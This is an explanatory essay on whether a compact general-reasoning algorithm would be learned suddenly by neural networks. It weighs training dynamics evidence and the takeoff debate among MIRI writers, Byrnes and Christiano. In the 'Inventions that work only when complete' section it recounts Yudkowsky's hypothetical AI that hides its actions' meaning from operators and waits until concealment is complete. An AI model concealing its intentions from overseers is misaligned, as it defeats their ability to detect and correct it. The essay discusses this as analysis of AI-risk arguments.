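# Must a Compact General Algorithm Be Learned Suddenly?

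## What "compact" and "sudden" mean, and how a network is trained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as a person can. Writers on AI risk have long argued about what would be inside one. Some think an AGI would rely mostly on a single short procedure, a general core that lets it reason well in any domain. Because the core is short, they conclude that a learning system will reason badly until the whole core appears at once. If so, a system could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed and corrected its misalignment (its pursuit of goals its makers never intended).

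*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, gives the simplest version of the argument that a compact algorithm would arrive suddenly. A simple technology might take only a few steps to discover, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a huge gain. AI Impacts judged this argument weak. Steven Byrnes relies on a version of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he expects a very sharp arrival mainly because he believes in an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also postulates a "phase change" once a system reaches AGI. Whether a compact algorithm must be learned suddenly depends on what "compact" and "sudden" mean, and on how a learning system acquires its procedures.

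### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes its input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this layer after layer until it produces an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are meaningless. Nobody writes a procedure for grammar or arithmetic into the network, so training has to find weights that carry one out.

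Training uses a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 4.6 if it was 1%, and zero if it was 100%. Training aims to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

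Gradient descent trains a network by working out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moving all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Take a toy network with one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)². If w starts at 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The slope is now −4.8, so w moves to 1.08 and the loss drops to about 3.69. The steps keep shrinking as w approaches 3. Training a real network adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, estimates the slope from a random batch of the data at each step, which takes less computation but adds some noise.

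Because each step is small, the weights change gradually, but the network's behaviour can still change suddenly when many small changes add up to flip its answers. Gradient descent is also local, meaning that it moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss from their current position. If one part of an algorithm improves the answers without the rest, training will tend to strengthen that part. If a part helps only when the others are in place, there may be little or nothing to push the weights towards it. The dispute over short algorithms therefore soon becomes a dispute about whether their parts are useful separately.

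To find out when a network learned something, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The Pythia models, a family of language models whose training history is public, come with 154 checkpoints for each run: one before training starts, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these checkpoints to find when particular abilities arrive. They studied five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each size that differed in their random starting weights.

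One of their tasks illustrates a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. The model reads a list of numbers that runs up to 9, starts again, and stops after the second 8. The model then has to supply the 9. Much of the computation happens in two attention heads, components that let the model, at one position in a text, draw on information from earlier positions. The previous-token head marks each position with the token just before it. The copy head, at the final 8, then looks back for a position marked "after an 8", finds the earlier 9 there, and copies it. Baherwani and colleagues report that the model needs both heads. The procedure has two parts and can be described in two sentences.

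### Two senses of "compact"

That example separates two meanings of "compact" that people often confuse. An algorithm can be compact because its full description is short. The formal measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. An algorithm can also be compact because it does not divide into separable parts. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on how fast AI might improve, uses the word in this second sense, which it glosses as "non-composite". General intelligence would be compact in this sense if a single universal method, rather than an assembly of many narrow ones, could handle real-world problems efficiently. The essay considers a contrasting "ensemble" hypothesis more likely.

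The essay illustrates this gap with AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No real computer could run it in full. Its definition is a few lines long, so its Kolmogorov complexity looks low, but the essay classes it as not compact, presumably because it pools an enormous collection of separate predictors. From here on, "compact" means short to describe, and the essay's property is called "non-composite".

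The rule for leap years is an everyday example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years are not, unless they are divisible by 400. This rule is very short, and we can score each of its three parts. Over a 400-year cycle, which has 97 leap years, someone who thinks that no year is a leap year makes 97 mistakes. The divide-by-4 part alone cuts that to 3, adding the exception for centuries leaves 1, and the last part leaves none. The exception for centuries helps only someone who already has the divide-by-4 part. Europe acquired the rule in stages. Julius Caesar's calendar used only the first part, and Pope Gregory XIII's reform added the other two in 1582, more than sixteen hundred years later.

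The code of a four-digit padlock is just as short, but getting three digits right doesn't open the lock. Some rules that networks learn work the same way, such as sparse parity, where the answer is the product of a few input signs hidden among many. Knowing that a rule is short therefore doesn't tell us whether getting part of it right helps. Byrnes points out that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page of a personal wiki that collects arguments on this question, puts the genome's information content at about 750 megabytes, and the share that concerns the brain must be smaller. This limits how long the algorithm can be, but doesn't show whether it has parts.

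A learning algorithm can be much shorter than what it learns. The genome specifies how a brain grows and learns, but not what an adult knows. Similarly, the rule of gradient descent takes a line or two, while the weights it produces may fill many gigabytes. Byrnes's core is a learning algorithm, which on his account people have yet to find. Others picture the core as something that training finds and stores in the weights. The wiki page includes both pictures, and supports the second by noting that evolution, a blind search, has already found a core once, if there is one. The difference affects how sudden the discovery would be, because researchers make discoveries over years of work in many laboratories, while gradient descent would find the core within a training run.

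### Four senses of "sudden"

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim of sudden arrival is not well defined until one specifies the sequence of models, the tasks and the scoring rule. Zhao adds that scale "is not the only axis" along which an ability can arrive suddenly.

The simplest kind of sudden learning is a behavioural jump, a rapid rise in a system's observable abilities over a short stretch of training steps. In the Pythia runs, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very small and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Late checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "sudden" there means within about 0.7% of the run. More frequent checkpoints might show a steep but continuous rise. The jump was mostly measured on one test question at a time, because its timing varies slightly between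 questions.

A mechanistic jump is a rapid change in the computation inside the network, whether or not its behaviour also changes rapidly. Baherwani and colleagues found one alongside the behavioural jump. Between the two checkpoints, the relevant heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to showing clear previous-token and copying patterns. Imposing the later attention patterns on the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance, which is fairly strong evidence that the earlier model lacked these patterns. However, the models were small and the tasks simple, and in other cases behaviour and mechanism do not change together. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity and saw abrupt jumps in the training curves, but their analysis showed that SGD had been making continual progress "invisible to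 loss and error metrics".

Much of the public discussion of emergence concerns a different kind of jump, one that appears across models of increasing size. Researchers train separate models of different sizes and compare them after training, rather than following one model as it learns. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts that a 2022 paper showed accuracy on some benchmarks staying near zero over several sizes and then rising sharply, and that a follow-up study found the rise became continuous for some of those abilities under a more continuous measure of success. Zhao explains the effect with a simple case. If an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the test records only whether the score has passed a fixed mark, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1.

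Some gaps between sizes have causes other than the scoring, however. In the Pythia experiments, some of the smaller models had not learned the repetition task by the end of training, depending on their random starting weights, whereas all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million weights had. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. So a large model may have an ability that a small one lacks partly because both stopped training at the same step, before the small one had made its jump.

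A release jump is a difference in ability between successive published models, measured over calendar time. AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of past progress. Its example is computer chess, where an advance in 2007 was worth a bit over five years at the earlier rate. Across all technologies it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, though it had not finished looking. Byrnes's claim also concerns calendar time. He estimates that a new kind of AI would take between zero and two years to go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to being superintelligent, and he does not rule out a single training run crossing both thresholds within the same week. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that much of modern language models also has a simple core that a 30-page guide could convey, yet reaching the present systems took many years of research and development.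 *Secret sauce for intelligence* adds that researchers might know the core early but lack the hardware to run it cheaply, so progress would look gradual.

None of these jumps implies the others. If a company trains a model for months with steady gains and publishes it once, the public sees a release jump that didn't happen in training. A circuit can also form suddenly in the middle of a training run without users of the finished model ever noticing.

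### What the inference leaves out

With the terms apart, one can write down what it would take to get from a short algorithm to a sudden and unannounced arrival:

1. The core of general reasoning is a compact algorithm.
2. No part of that algorithm does useful work until the whole is in place.
3. A learner cannot approach the algorithm by degrees.
4. Nothing inside the system shows that it is getting closer.

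The bare inference contains only the first of these. The others concern different things (the algorithm, the learner, and what an observer can measure), and each can fail even if the others hold. The leap-year rule is compact and has useful parts. Sparse parity is nearly the opposite, since knowing some of the hidden inputs does not help to predict the answer. Barak and colleagues found that SGD still gradually amplifies the correct solution there, rather than "stumble in the dark" until it finds the right combination by chance. So a network can approach a solution gradually even when the solution's parts are useless on their own.

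*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) offers some older evidence about learners that have something useful to pick up early. In its experiments, a simple classifier accounted for the network's early progress, and SGD then moved on to more complex classifiers while retaining the simple one's contribution. This tendency was observed in those classifiers and does not show that every compact algorithm has a simpler version that a network can learn first.

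The number of premises needed depends on the conclusion. A sudden change in behaviour requires only that the algorithm not improve the network's answers until it is nearly complete. The third premise must hold as well if the weights are to reach the algorithm with no gradual build-up. The worry about misalignment depends most on the fourth, because an observer who could measure the network's progress towards the algorithm might have time to act even if the behaviour changed suddenly.

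The claim that a compact algorithm must be learned suddenly covers all compact algorithms, so one clear counterexample defeats it. The calendar is a counterexample for human societies. For neural networks, a counterexample would be a compact rule that gradient descent demonstrably learns in usable stages. Such a case would not settle how likely general reasoning is to resemble the padlock rather than the calendar. AI Impacts makes a weaker, probabilistic objection of this kind, that people have invented many simple things but large jumps have been rare.

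## The case that general reasoning arrives all at once

Writers who expect general reasoning to arrive suddenly rarely rely only on the claim that its algorithm is short. They also try to explain why training would lead very different systems to reason the same way, and why a partial version of that reasoning would be of little use. The most prominent of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group known for its warnings about advanced AI.

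### Why training would head for a single core

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that some questions have something like a single answer. What is the world really like? How does one find out? Which actions would bring about a given result? A system that gets these wrong makes bad predictions, and bad predictions raise its loss. If its beliefs are wrong, training corrects the beliefs, and if its way of forming beliefs is faulty, training corrects that too. So any simple training process should push very different systems towards the same answers. (Yudkowsky thinks nothing corrects a system's goals in this way, which is why he expects its abilities to spread further than its alignment.)

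He also thinks that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of a collection of special-purpose tricks. In his view, training finds general methods easily. For example, any algorithm that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, illustrated this idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The essay describes a "sharp left turn", the moment when an AI's abilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. Soares calls good reasoning an attractor well, meaning that systems move towards it from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and he believes that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic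 underlie every fact about adding and dividing apples. In his account, the sharp left turn happens when the system slides into the well.

This is a reasonable case for where training will end up, but not for how fast it will get there. In the toy network from the previous section, the value 3 is an attractor. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to 3 halves in about three steps. With a step size of 0.001, halving takes about 350 steps, even though the bowl is the same. Progress is also fastest at the start and slowest near the bottom, whereas sudden learning would mean a long wait followed by a leap.

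Some wells do behave as Soares's argument requires. Suppose x is the share of the core in place, and x grows at the rate x(1 − x), so growth is slow while there is little to build on. If x starts at one millionth, it takes 11.6 units of time to reach 10% and only another 4.4 to reach 90%. Someone who notices the core only once a tenth of it is in place sees nothing for a long time and then a surge. But x grows by a nearly constant percentage per unit of time during the whole wait, so someone who could measure it early could predict the surge.

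Whether the change is sudden therefore depends on the shape of the well, and Soares does not argue for a particular shape. He offers the well as one reason to expect the turn eventually, if developers push their systems far enough. He says he is summarizing his view of the turn, not defending it, and his evidence for speed is how abruptly humans outdid the other animals. He also says that a system needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things, since humans outperform chimpanzees at many skills while still reasoning rather badly by an ideal standard. If a partial fall is already that useful, training may reward each part of the descent.

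Yudkowsky's mechanism raises the same difficulty. Suppose it rains on 70% of days with a certain kind of sky. A forecaster who always says 50% has an average loss of 0.693, and the best possible forecaster, who says 70%, has a loss of 0.611. One who says 60% has a loss of 0.632, so making half the correction achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement. If wrong predictions are always penalized, each partial correction reduces the penalty. This favours gradual learning, unless the core of general reasoning is like the padlock code, where a nearly right answer is no better than a wrong one. Yudkowsky gives no reason to think it is.

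His direct evidence for speed comes from cases such as AlphaZero and the human species. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day. Human technology advanced in a very short burst compared with the pace of natural selection. He concludes that fast gains "seem likely" and that many alignment problems would then appear at about the same time. His argument requires capabilities to jump too quickly in calendar time for developers to deal with the problems one by one, though the jump could span several training runs.

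Soares needs only the narrower claim that a single system's behaviour will jump, because he expects its abilities to leap and its alignment to fail at the same time. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay meant to explain the basics behind MIRI's list, makes the boldest claim about timing: once people can build a general AI capable of science and engineering, it is likely to vastly outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". The difference between "immediately" and "very quickly" matters to anyone who hopes to study the system before it outperforms humans.

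### Whether generality comes in degrees

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis tries to supply the missing step by arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. If he is right, a system that fell only partway into Soares's well would not have partial general intelligence.

Ruthenis has two analogies for this, one of which is Turing-completeness. A set of rules is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. This is a yes-or-no property, and a small change can make the difference. A simple machine that stores items only in a stack, and can reach only the top one, can check whether the brackets in a formula match, but some computations are beyond it however long it runs. With a second stack, it can compute anything that any computer can.

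The other analogy is probability theory. A short list of reasonable demands on how to reason under uncertainty leaves only one possible set of rules, and Ruthenis says that reasoners who depart from those rules malfunction badly. He infers that the world may allow only one way of having certain abilities. But in the earlier example, a rain forecaster who departs slightly from the ideal does only slightly worse. Probability theory therefore doesn't show that an ability is all-or-nothing, even when only one set of rules is correct, so the argument depends on Turing-completeness.

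Ruthenis thinks that human minds are universal in a similar way. People can represent any mathematical object and combine many objects into a new one, as when they treat a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. In the discussion below his essay, he wrote that a general mind needs both machinery that can build a representation of any new situation and a planner that can use any such representation without practice.

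His example is a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe. Someone tells her the rules and gives her an hour to think before she plays against a machine that moves at random. She will win easily. She can see from the rules alone that the centre square is a good move, and Ruthenis doesn't think she wins mainly by playing practice games in her head. A mind without a planner that can do this would need trial and error for every new concept, so it would gain little from new concepts. The planner also has little use in a mind that never forms new concepts. This is the best argument in the essay, because it gives a specific reason why the parts of the core might be worth little separately.

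A commenter replied that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, for example, updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next colour according to its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule is a table with eight entries, and it is Turing-complete. The commenter asked what one would expect to see if the threshold for general intelligence were equally low and the neural networks of 1995 had already crossed it.

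Ruthenis answered that people would then have found the algorithm by hand long ago and used it in all their software. He believes that it is useful only with a rich model of the world, which small networks did not have. The commenter objected that a low threshold doesn't make abilities easy to acquire, because a tiny universal machine can run any program but someone still has to find the program. Engineers have combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms for decades, and to the commenter's knowledge even approximations of the idealized agent AIXI have not brought comparable gains. On this view, humans differ from other animals because language and culture let them accumulate better concepts, which is a continuous process.

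The commenter's argument is stronger. If the core is worth little without a rich model of the world, as Ruthenis says, then ability depends heavily on that model, which grows gradually. The analogy to Turing-completeness also leaves out memory, which the definition assumes is unlimited. What a real computer can do depends on how much memory it has. These points don't refute the claim that a system either can or can't plan with brand-new concepts, but they do undermine the inference that gaining this ability would produce a leap in what the system achieves.

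Ruthenis partly allows for this. He distinguishes a mechanistic discontinuity, when the core comes together, from a slightly later discontinuity in capability, when the system starts using the core well. At first the core may have little computing power, the system may rarely call on it, and older habits may override it. His argument therefore requires both discontinuities.

He doubts that developers could do much with the interval. A system with a weak core would still run mostly on its older machinery, so developers experimenting on it would mostly learn about that machinery. The interval might also be very short. Developers already train networks with enormous amounts of computation, and if the core needs far less than that, both discontinuities could fall within a few steps of a single run. This last point assumes that existing networks lack the core. Ruthenis believed so in 2023, partly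 because the ideas that language models produced then seemed stale to him, but he admitted that nobody could settle the question by looking at the models' answers.

He also compares the arrival of general intelligence to grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. On his account, gradient descent gradually builds the machinery, which then "snaps together". He claims that this gradual approach to the core would bring no visible benefit until the end, and that nobody would see it without much better tools for inspecting networks.

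This leaves Ruthenis with a puzzle, because gradient descent strengthens part of a network only if doing so lowers the loss. Either there is a faint signal from the start, as Barak and colleagues found with sparse parity, or the parts of the core first develop because they are useful for something else. Ruthenis raises the second possibility in a footnote, where he suggests that the core might grow out of an earlier, advanced planning module. The system would then have a useful but not general planner before it had the core.

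### Ingredients that work only in combination

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, has a different reason to expect a threshold. In his review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he says that open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. Evolution does this through variation, selection and inheritance, and science also does all three.

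Byrnes was replying to Quintin Pope, who had argued that AI would not repeat the sharp break that humans made, because language models already absorb ideas in bulk, as humans do and other animals do not. Byrnes thinks Pope's argument covers only the first ingredient. AlphaZero could improve without human help because a simulator determined which games it had won, and proof-checking software can do the same job for mathematics. But mathematicians built their subject from scratch without such software, because they could tell whether an idea made sense. Byrnes thinks that people use the same judgement in fields with no simulator, such as law and military strategy, and that an AI with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond existing knowledge.

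A commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggested arithmetic that suits Byrnes's argument well. Suppose each good idea leads, on average, to r further good ideas. One idea then yields a total of 1 + r + r² + ... ideas, which equals 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it has no limit once r reaches 1.

All three ingredients contribute to r. Suppose a system proposes ten follow-ups to each idea, and recognizes and keeps 5% of them as good. Then r is 0.5, and progress soon dies out. At 9%, r is 0.9 and the system gets ten ideas from one. At 11%, r is 1.1 and the process never stops. If the system proposes nothing, can't tell good ideas from bad ones, or forgets what it has learned, r is zero. So a small improvement in one ingredient can make an unlimited difference, but only if the others are in place.

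The same arithmetic weakens the case for a leap without warning. Anyone who counts the system's ideas would see the totals rise from 2 to 5 to 10 before the threshold. Growth just past the threshold may also be slow. When r is 1.1, each round brings only 10% more ideas than the last, and a tenfold increase takes about 24 rounds. Those rounds could take a day or several decades, depending on how long each one lasts.

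Byrnes thinks the change could come in one training run with a better learning algorithm, but he would bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years. His argument requires only a jump in capability over calendar time, so it would hold even if every training run showed smooth progress.

It is less clear that the third ingredient is missing from current systems, or that it would arrive all at once. When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought that language models could judge ideas to some extent, but that their judgements did not accumulate. A model that notices an error in one conversation keeps the same weights afterwards, so it does not drop the mistaken belief for good, as a person can. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he held to this view but gave up his old prediction that language models would "plateau", because they keep improving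 in some respects. He also said that, if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated how much they can do.

In the interview, Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years, with no new training data. He thinks they would not build up a body of science the way humanity did. A commenter objected that human knowledge, too, outlives individuals only because each generation teaches the next, and that a million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, which developers could use to train the next model. Byrnes replied that this training would reinforce the models' own mistakes and make them worse over time, though he allowed that a careful version might "work a little bit". Another commenter thought that checking the material first, through experiments and human review, would make a big difference.

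Neither side cited an experiment in this exchange, but developers can test the question. If the commenters are right, accumulation can improve in stages, r will rise gradually, and people will see more and more useful work before the threshold. If Byrnes is right, patches of this kind will fail, and the ingredient will have to come from a new kind of learning algorithm.

### How much work remains after the threshold

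In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that once such a new algorithm did anything impressive, it would take between zero and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes progress will continue from language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their power by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but makes it hard for them to go beyond what humans know. A brain-like system would instead have to work out almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do intellectual work worth noticing, it would already have overcome nearly every obstacle, and its makers could then enlarge it, speed it up and copy it.

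Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a smoother path, argues that developers could use size, speed and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reached human level, so these advantages would not all arrive at the end. Byrnes takes this argument seriously but answers that a smooth path needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things while holding it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, though this is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has built the technology yet.

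His estimate also depends on when one starts counting. Byrnes agrees that a new kind of AI would need a lot of work before it seemed relevant, and he expects most of that work to happen in obscure research on toy models. Progress there could be quite gradual, but the AI's arrival would still seem sudden to the world because few people had been watching. The public might not even see a jump at release, since he doubts that developers would put such a system into use before it became superintelligent.

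AlphaZero is a better analogy for fast progress than for a sudden jump. Byrnes quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who describes the ratings of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a curve that "just keeps going up". Human level is not a special point on the curve, so a steady climb can pass it quickly without any discontinuity.

Byrnes partly answers AI Impacts' objection that large jumps are rare. He concedes that valuable technologies seldom make sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and perhaps nuclear chain reactions. These examples show that a simple and valuable idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that this is likely in any given case. His argument therefore rests mainly on the human brain, which he takes as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists.

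Neither Byrnes nor Ruthenis expects the core to appear from making a language model larger, so the dispute over whether benchmark scores really jump with model size has little bearing on their arguments. Evidence against them would have to show that the parts of general reasoning are useful before the whole is complete.

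## The case that general reasoning is put together in useful pieces

Paul Christiano thinks the parts of general reasoning will be useful early, because developers will work hard to make them useful. He argued this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", where "takeoff" means the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript.

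### A slightly worse version first

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much, so large effects should come before enormous ones. He therefore forecasts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. That is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

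The argument relies on people seeking profit. Suppose a company could justify raising a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano thinks someone else could almost certainly have justified raising half that sum six months earlier, for a less capable AI that would still transform the world and earn huge profits in the meantime.

He applies the same reasoning to universality, by which he means the capacity to learn on its own and eventually reach any level of ability, given enough time. If universality is very helpful, designers will sacrifice speed or low cost to get it as soon as they can, so the first universal systems would be weak. This is a good answer to Ruthenis because, if he is right, universality could be a yes-or-no property and gaining it would still not cause a leap.

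Christiano's gradual path could still be short. Once AI has made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, he said, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year. He also allows that the path may not be gradual, and Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Inventions that work only when complete

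Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker system would come first but denied that it would matter nearly as much as the final one. A system with 19 of the 20 crucial ideas needn't have 95% of the final system's ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly 80% slower. The first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, could almost sustain its own chain reaction an hour before it did, but in that state it was of little use as a source of power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

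Some thresholds also come from an AI's surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It would wait, because it would expect them to catch it. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would act. Its operators would see a sudden change even though its abilities had grown smoothly.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defended Christiano on the Wright Flyer in a later conversation, which she published with Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects continuity in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Few people were trying to improve the height of powered flights, so it could jump, and powered flight did little for travellers until long after the first one. Cotra added that, on Christiano's view, transformative AI has already had its first flight, and it was not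 immediately a huge deal. Yudkowsky replied that the Flyer just happened one day, and that nobody could have predicted it by studying earlier vehicles.

Cotra's point shows that an invention can start working all at once and still take years to matter. Whether AI would follow the same pattern depends on how easily people could improve the first working version. Yudkowsky thinks they could do it very easily, using shortcuts that didn't exist for aircraft. Unlike a brain, a working AI could grow 100 times larger if its owners used 100 times as many chips, and some of its thinking could run 10,000 times faster.

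### Secrets and crowded fields

Christiano's argument also requires developers to know roughly which path to AGI will be valuable. Yudkowsky doubts that they will. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something people could find out but few yet know. If the path to AGI is a secret, one group could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Heavy investment in AI as a whole would not prevent this. Companies were spending billions on software when a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo using Google's chips.

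Christiano agrees that progress can jump in neglected fields. He thinks AlphaGo shows what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that even this jump equalled only a few years of ordinary progress. He expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI is close, leaving few easy gains. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might fail completely until somebody told its makers about one missing technique. Christiano answered that this happens all the time in individual projects but not at the frontier, where people have already tried the obvious improvements. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if annual spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

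Carl Shulman, who also took part in the later conversation, argued that continuous progress is more likely. Thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and their ideas, including those in computer science, have rarely produced enormous jumps. He already expects progress to accelerate as AI speeds up AI research. An algorithm that also brought an unprecedented leap, without weaker versions before it, would be a "separate, additional miracle" at the same time.

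Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, so we can't learn it from the history of ships and bridges. He is right that history can't settle whether the algorithm exists, but it is evidence about how people find good designs, and therefore about whether they would be likely to find this one without first finding weaker versions. It is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent does within one training run. Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly overall, in steps whose size depends on when companies choose to release something, and his view doesn't require every run to be smooth.

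### The bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction to bet on. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and inertia will keep weaker AI from doing much to the economy, and he expects the world to end soon after anyone finds the core of general reasoning, so he would have little chance to collect on a bet. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of tests would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried that each side would claim the existing trends as support for its own view.

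They did settle on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Google and OpenAI both announced systems that reached the gold standard in 2025, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result. If the two forecasts fairly represent the two views, this result should at least double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's.

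They weren't very good samples. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in machine theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that both systems solved the same five problems, which were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and failed the sixth, which was much harder than anything AI had solved. Steady progress past a fixed threshold could easily produce that result.

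### Many skills and a way of choosing among them

Christiano's argument allows for a single core, provided that weak versions of it come first, but under the ensemble hypothesis there is no single core. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes general ability on this view as many narrow problem-solvers, plus methods for picking the right ones, creating new ones and combining their results. The rival hypothesis is that general ability comes from a single, efficient, non-composite method. The efficiency requirement rules out blind search, which eventually solves any problem with a finite number of possible answers.

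The essay's test is whether learning transfers between domains. If there is a non-composite core, a system that improves at prediction in one domain should improve in many others, including new ones. If general ability is an ensemble, the system will have to learn most domains separately. For example, one could train a copy of a model further on chemistry alone and check whether it improves at law and chess. A small improvement would be hard to interpret, because chemistry and law both involve careful reading. Large gains in domains with no obvious skill in common would be strong evidence for a core.

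The essay's main evidence for an ensemble comes from the human brain. People with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognizing objects, and an extremely rare condition has the reverse effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. A fully general method for recognizing things should not narrow like this. But the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille. These facts fit a general learning method that produces specialized parts, so they don't rule out Byrnes's core, which is a learning algorithm. They also concern perception, which is much older than abstract reasoning and may have a different structure.

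A weak point of the ensemble hypothesis is the method that chooses among the skills. If a system can create a suitable skill for any new problem, the method that creates it is itself very general and looks much like the planner that Ruthenis describes. The two hypotheses are then similar, and the main question is whether a poor chooser is useful. It probably is, if the skills are good. Unlike a padlock code, which opens nothing until it is complete, a chooser that picks the right skill six times in ten solves six problems in ten.

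Separate skills would also make progress look smooth even if a network learned each one abruptly. If 1,000 skills arrived at random moments spread evenly over a training run, the network would have about 500 of them halfway through, and a graph of the total would look almost like a straight line. But if each task required ten of those skills at once, the network could do only about 0.1% of the tasks halfway through the run and about 35% after 90% of it. Someone who tested only these harder tasks would see almost no progress for most of the run and then a surge, even though the skills accumulated steadily.

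### A flat curve over a growing mechanism

Something similar may happen inside a single circuit, even when its parts are useless separately. On the hidden-progress view, training strengthens the mechanism little by little while the network's answers barely change. Suppose a circuit has three parts whose strengths multiply. When each part is at a fifth of its full strength, the circuit has less than 1% of its full effect. That rises to 12.5% when each part is at half strength and 51% at four-fifths. Measuring the parts would show steady growth long before the answers improved. The sparse-parity experiments of Barak and colleagues are a leading example, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in grokking.

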